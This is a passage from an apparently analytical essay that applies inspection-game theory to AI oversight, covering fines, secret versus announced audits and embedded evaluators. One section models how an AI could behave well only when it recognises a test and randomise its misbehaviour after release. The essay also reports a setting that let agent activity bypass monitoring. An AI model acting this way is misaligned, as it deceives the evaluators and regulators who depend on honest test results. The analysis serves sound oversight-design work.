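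If the developer keeps the gain even when caught, it expects 1 − 3*ps* from violating. This might happen if it had already sold the product. If it also loses the gain, perhaps because the Commission orders it to withdraw the model, it expects (1 − *ps*) − 3*ps* = 1 − 4*ps*. The break-even rates are:

| Chance that an evaluation leads to the fine | Developer keeps the gain | Developer also loses the gain |
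| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | None is enough | 5/6 |

A power to stop sales thus partly substitutes for a higher fine. The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

The fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it weakens as an AI company grows. If turnover has since tripled, a fine of 3 per cent of the old figure is 1 per cent of the new one. A developer that gained 1 per cent of current turnover from a violation would then break even if detection were certain and it kept the gain when caught. If it had to give up the gain, it would break even at a detection probability of 1/2.

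The chance of a fine may also be much lower than the chance of discovery. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1.3 per cent of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Many of those investigations may have found nothing wrong, so this figure is not an estimate of *s*. But an AI regulator that usually responded to violations with a reprimand would deter little, even if it evaluated developers often.

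### When the model recognises the test

An AI model can lower *s* by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. If evaluators would otherwise catch a fault half the time, and the model recognises and passes a fifth of the tests, *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the break-even rate in the running example rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If it recognises three fifths of the tests, *s* falls to 0.2 and the evaluators would have to come every time.

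*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a finding that OpenAI's model o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2 per cent of cases early in one stage of training, and in more than 20 per cent later. These figures cover only what the model wrote, so they don't show how often it noticed a test without mentioning it, or how often noticing a test changed its behaviour.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a model and then decides whether to release another. If the test is good enough, the model cannot distinguish it from release. Suppose that the evaluator releases the second copy only if the first behaves well, and that the model gains 1 by misbehaving after release and 0 otherwise. A model that misbehaves with probability *x* in either situation gets *x*(1 − *x*) on average. The maximum is 1/4, at *x*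 = 1/2, while always misbehaving and never misbehaving both bring 0. Sugden's objection does not apply here, because randomising gives the model a strictly higher expected payoff than either pure strategy.

Further tests reduce the model's expected gain. If it must pass nine tests before release, it does best to misbehave one time in ten, and its expected gain falls to about 0.04. But a model that recognises every test can pass all nine and then misbehave after release, for a gain of 1.

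A surprise visit to the company does not stop a model from recognising a test, because the model responds to clues in the questions and does not need to know when an inspector is coming. The developer may not know that its model behaves differently when tested, in which case a penalty can only encourage it to look harder. Evaluators could instead read records of the model's ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise. Copies from earlier in training may also reveal behaviour that the final model hides. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, argues that testing only the final version will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. It wants third parties to examine training runs as well.

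### What developers would have to believe

An equilibrium between one agency and one factory needs two matching estimates. AI evaluation involves several developers and evaluators whose decisions affect each other. An evaluation team that is busy at one company cannot visit another, and a developer may gain more from skipping a safety test if it thinks a rival is about to release a model. The theorem for two players does not apply to such a game, and the theorem for three or more players also requires a common prior and common knowledge of everyone's conjectures.

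It is hard to see where common priors about the visit rate would come from. Developers could learn the rate from experience, but they have had very little. If the chance of a visit is 0.2 per quarter, a developer will see no visit in five quarters with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33. If the chance is 0.05, the probability is 0.77. Five quarters without a visit would therefore be unsurprising at either rate.

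A developer that first thought the two rates equally likely would now assign a 70 per cent probability to the lower one. A rival that first assigned 90 per cent to the higher rate would still assign it 79 per cent. Waiting longer would bring their estimates closer together, but after another five quarters the evaluators might be using different methods on quite different models.

Publishing the inspection rate would remove much of the difficulty of lacking a common prior, because an inspector who commits to a rate and announces it first doesn't need one. Each developer would still need to know the chance that a visit catches a violation. This is an inference from theory, and nobody has tried it on AI developers. Evidence from tax audits is mixed, and Uruguayan firms that received letters stating an audit probability did not respond to its size.

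Developers also need a reason to believe the published rate, and in a small industry the number of visits is weak evidence. With five developers and four quarters, an agency makes 20 draws a year. At a rate of 0.4 it should make eight visits on average, but an honest agency will make four or fewer in about one year in twenty, so an agency that secretly halved its rate could blame chance. A verifiable draw would let outsiders recompute every result later and confirm the rate, which matters more for an agency with five developers than for one with a thousand factories. If several organisations evaluate developers, a secret shared schedule would also keep them from visiting the same company at once.

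A developer cannot learn from a lottery how good the evaluators are. If the published rate is 0.45 and the true *s* is 0.5, a violation carries a 22.5 per cent risk of detection, which is enough for deterrence in the running example. A developer that thinks *s* is only 0.4 will estimate the risk at 18 per cent and violate. Evaluators could reduce such disagreements by publishing the share of deliberately planted faults they find. This suggestion is also an inference from the model, and its drawback is that developers would learn from a poor result that they had little to fear.

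### Secret and announced audits in two recent models

Lin and colleagues study whether an auditor of AI companies should disclose how much it inspects. Their subject is machine unlearning, the removal of a person's data from a model that has already learned from it. Deletion makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do it badly. It chooses a level ε, where 0 means complete deletion and higher numbers mean weaker deletion. The auditor chooses a number of tests *m* and, in the main version of the model, detects non-compliance with probability

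1 − e^(−*m*ε).

A worse violation is easier to find. Three tests catch a company with probability 0.78 when ε = 0.5 and 0.95 when ε = 1. Both sides choose at the same time in the secret version of the game, while in the disclosed version the auditor announces *m* and the company responds.

Lin and colleagues prove that disclosure always raises the auditor's payoff, as announcing a rate does in the basic game. However, that payoff includes revenue from fines as well as the quality of deletion. If the auditor cares enough about fines and costs, it will announce fewer tests than it would have carried out in secret, and the company will delete less thoroughly. Disclosure can therefore benefit the auditor but leave the people whose data the model has learned worse off. An authority should decide what it wants to achieve before publishing a rate.

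In the model, an auditor may also run fewer tests when violations get worse. If a fine is worth 100 times the cost of a test, the auditor's best reply is about 7.8 tests when ε = 0.5 but only 4.6 when ε = 1, because a bigger violation takes fewer tests to find. Lin and colleagues think this may help explain why China has reduced its data audits, though they offer only a loose comparison with the EU. Their experiments used a small model that recognises handwritten digits, so the theorems are more informative than the reported gains.

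Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a compliance figure twelve times. An auditor checks four of the reports, which a computer selects at random. If the company knows which four, it reports honestly in those rounds and adds 0.05 to the figure in the other eight, and the auditor never notices. When the draw is secret, the auditor catches both a company that inflates every report and one that guesses which four will be checked and reports honestly only in those rounds. This happens in all 30 simulated runs, usually within the first few reports.

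This supports the distinction between an announced rate and an announced visit. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because Burnat and Davidson neither specify payoffs nor solve for an equilibrium. The simulated companies also cheat in most rounds and do not stop. A company that inflated just one report would face only a 1/3 chance (4/12) of an audit in that round.

In the simulation, a company can also cheat in a way that secrecy cannot prevent. The auditor tolerates differences small enough to be due to chance, and tolerates larger ones when a report covers fewer people. For a figure near 0.5, the tolerance is about 0.031 with 1,000 people and 0.098 with 100. A company that reports on only 100 people can therefore add 0.05 every time, and the auditor will miss it even after checking all twelve reports (*p* = 1 and *s* = 0 in the inspection game). A minimum sample size would fix this,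 but it would also flag an honest company that had few people to report on.

### Surprise visits or a permanent presence?

The case for unannounced inspections is strongest where a developer can quickly change something and then change it back. METR found that changing a single setting at Anthropic could cause the activity of the company's AI agents to be mislabeled and to bypass the monitoring system. There is no suggestion that Anthropic used this flaw to mislead anyone. But a company that wanted to mislead inspectors could correct such a setting an hour before an announced visit, and its staff could move awkward conversations to another channel.

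A large training run, by contrast, occupies many computers for weeks, and evaluators can find it long afterwards if the company keeps reliable records that it cannot alter. They could then announce the visit without losing much. In the Danish hospital trial, surprise did not help surveyors find more problems, which is a reason to doubt that keeping the date secret matters in every inspection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar point about targets that are difficult to manipulate in advance.

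A permanent team removes the need to choose inspection dates, and in the model it raises *p* to 1. This is most valuable when a single evaluation is likely to miss the violation. At *s* = 0.25, random visits have to come in four periods out of five, and a permanent team would be simpler. Such a team should also get better at finding problems as it learns the company's systems. METR called one of the flaws it found at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of those systems. By contrast, the investigators at OpenAI had planned to stay two days and needed six. Even then they could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

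Even evaluators who are always present cannot examine everything at once. If a team can check only 8 of 20 controls each quarter, the developer will want to know which 8. This is the same inspection game, except that the developer is guessing targets instead of dates. The evaluators should therefore keep some of their choices random and secret. This includes "risk-weighted" checks, because a developer that can predict where evaluators expect trouble will cut corners elsewhere. Evaluators who stay for years may also grow too close to the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that colleagues based outside the company periodically review their findings. Those reviewers could come unannounced.

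Developers have reasonable worries about both arrangements. Visitors may see trade secrets or overhear conversations unrelated to the evaluation, and a court might later order them to hand over their notes. Strict need-to-know access and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would reduce the first risk. Surprise visits would also require developers to arrange all this at short notice. In international nuclear inspections, states approve individual inspectors in advance. An AI developer could partly solve the problem in a similar way, by vetting a pool of evaluators, preparing their devices and signing the legal agreements beforehand, so that only the date and the target remained secret.

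The cost depends on how well the evaluators detect violations. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that an audit at one of the two highest levels, with continuous access, could cost several million dollars a year. If *s* is 0.5, the running example requires a visit in 40 per cent of quarters, or 1.6 visits a year, which would cost roughly $0.5 million to $1 million. If *s* is 0.25, it requires 3.2 visits a year, at roughly $1 million to $2 million. Since a limited audit can last from a few weeks to a few months, 3.2 of them could fill most of the year. Surprise visits are much cheaper than a permanent team only if each visit has a good chance of detecting a violation.

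Neither arrangement deters much without a penalty. The embedded evaluators of late 2026 depend on the companies' own promises, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions that a contract could let a developer withdraw before publication. If a developer caught in a violation loses only its gain, then *f* = 0 and the formula gives a break-even rate of 1/*s*, which is never below 1. Bad publicity would add to *f*, but only if the findings became public. Before the evaluators arrive, a developer that wanted its promise to be credible could give up the right to withdraw.
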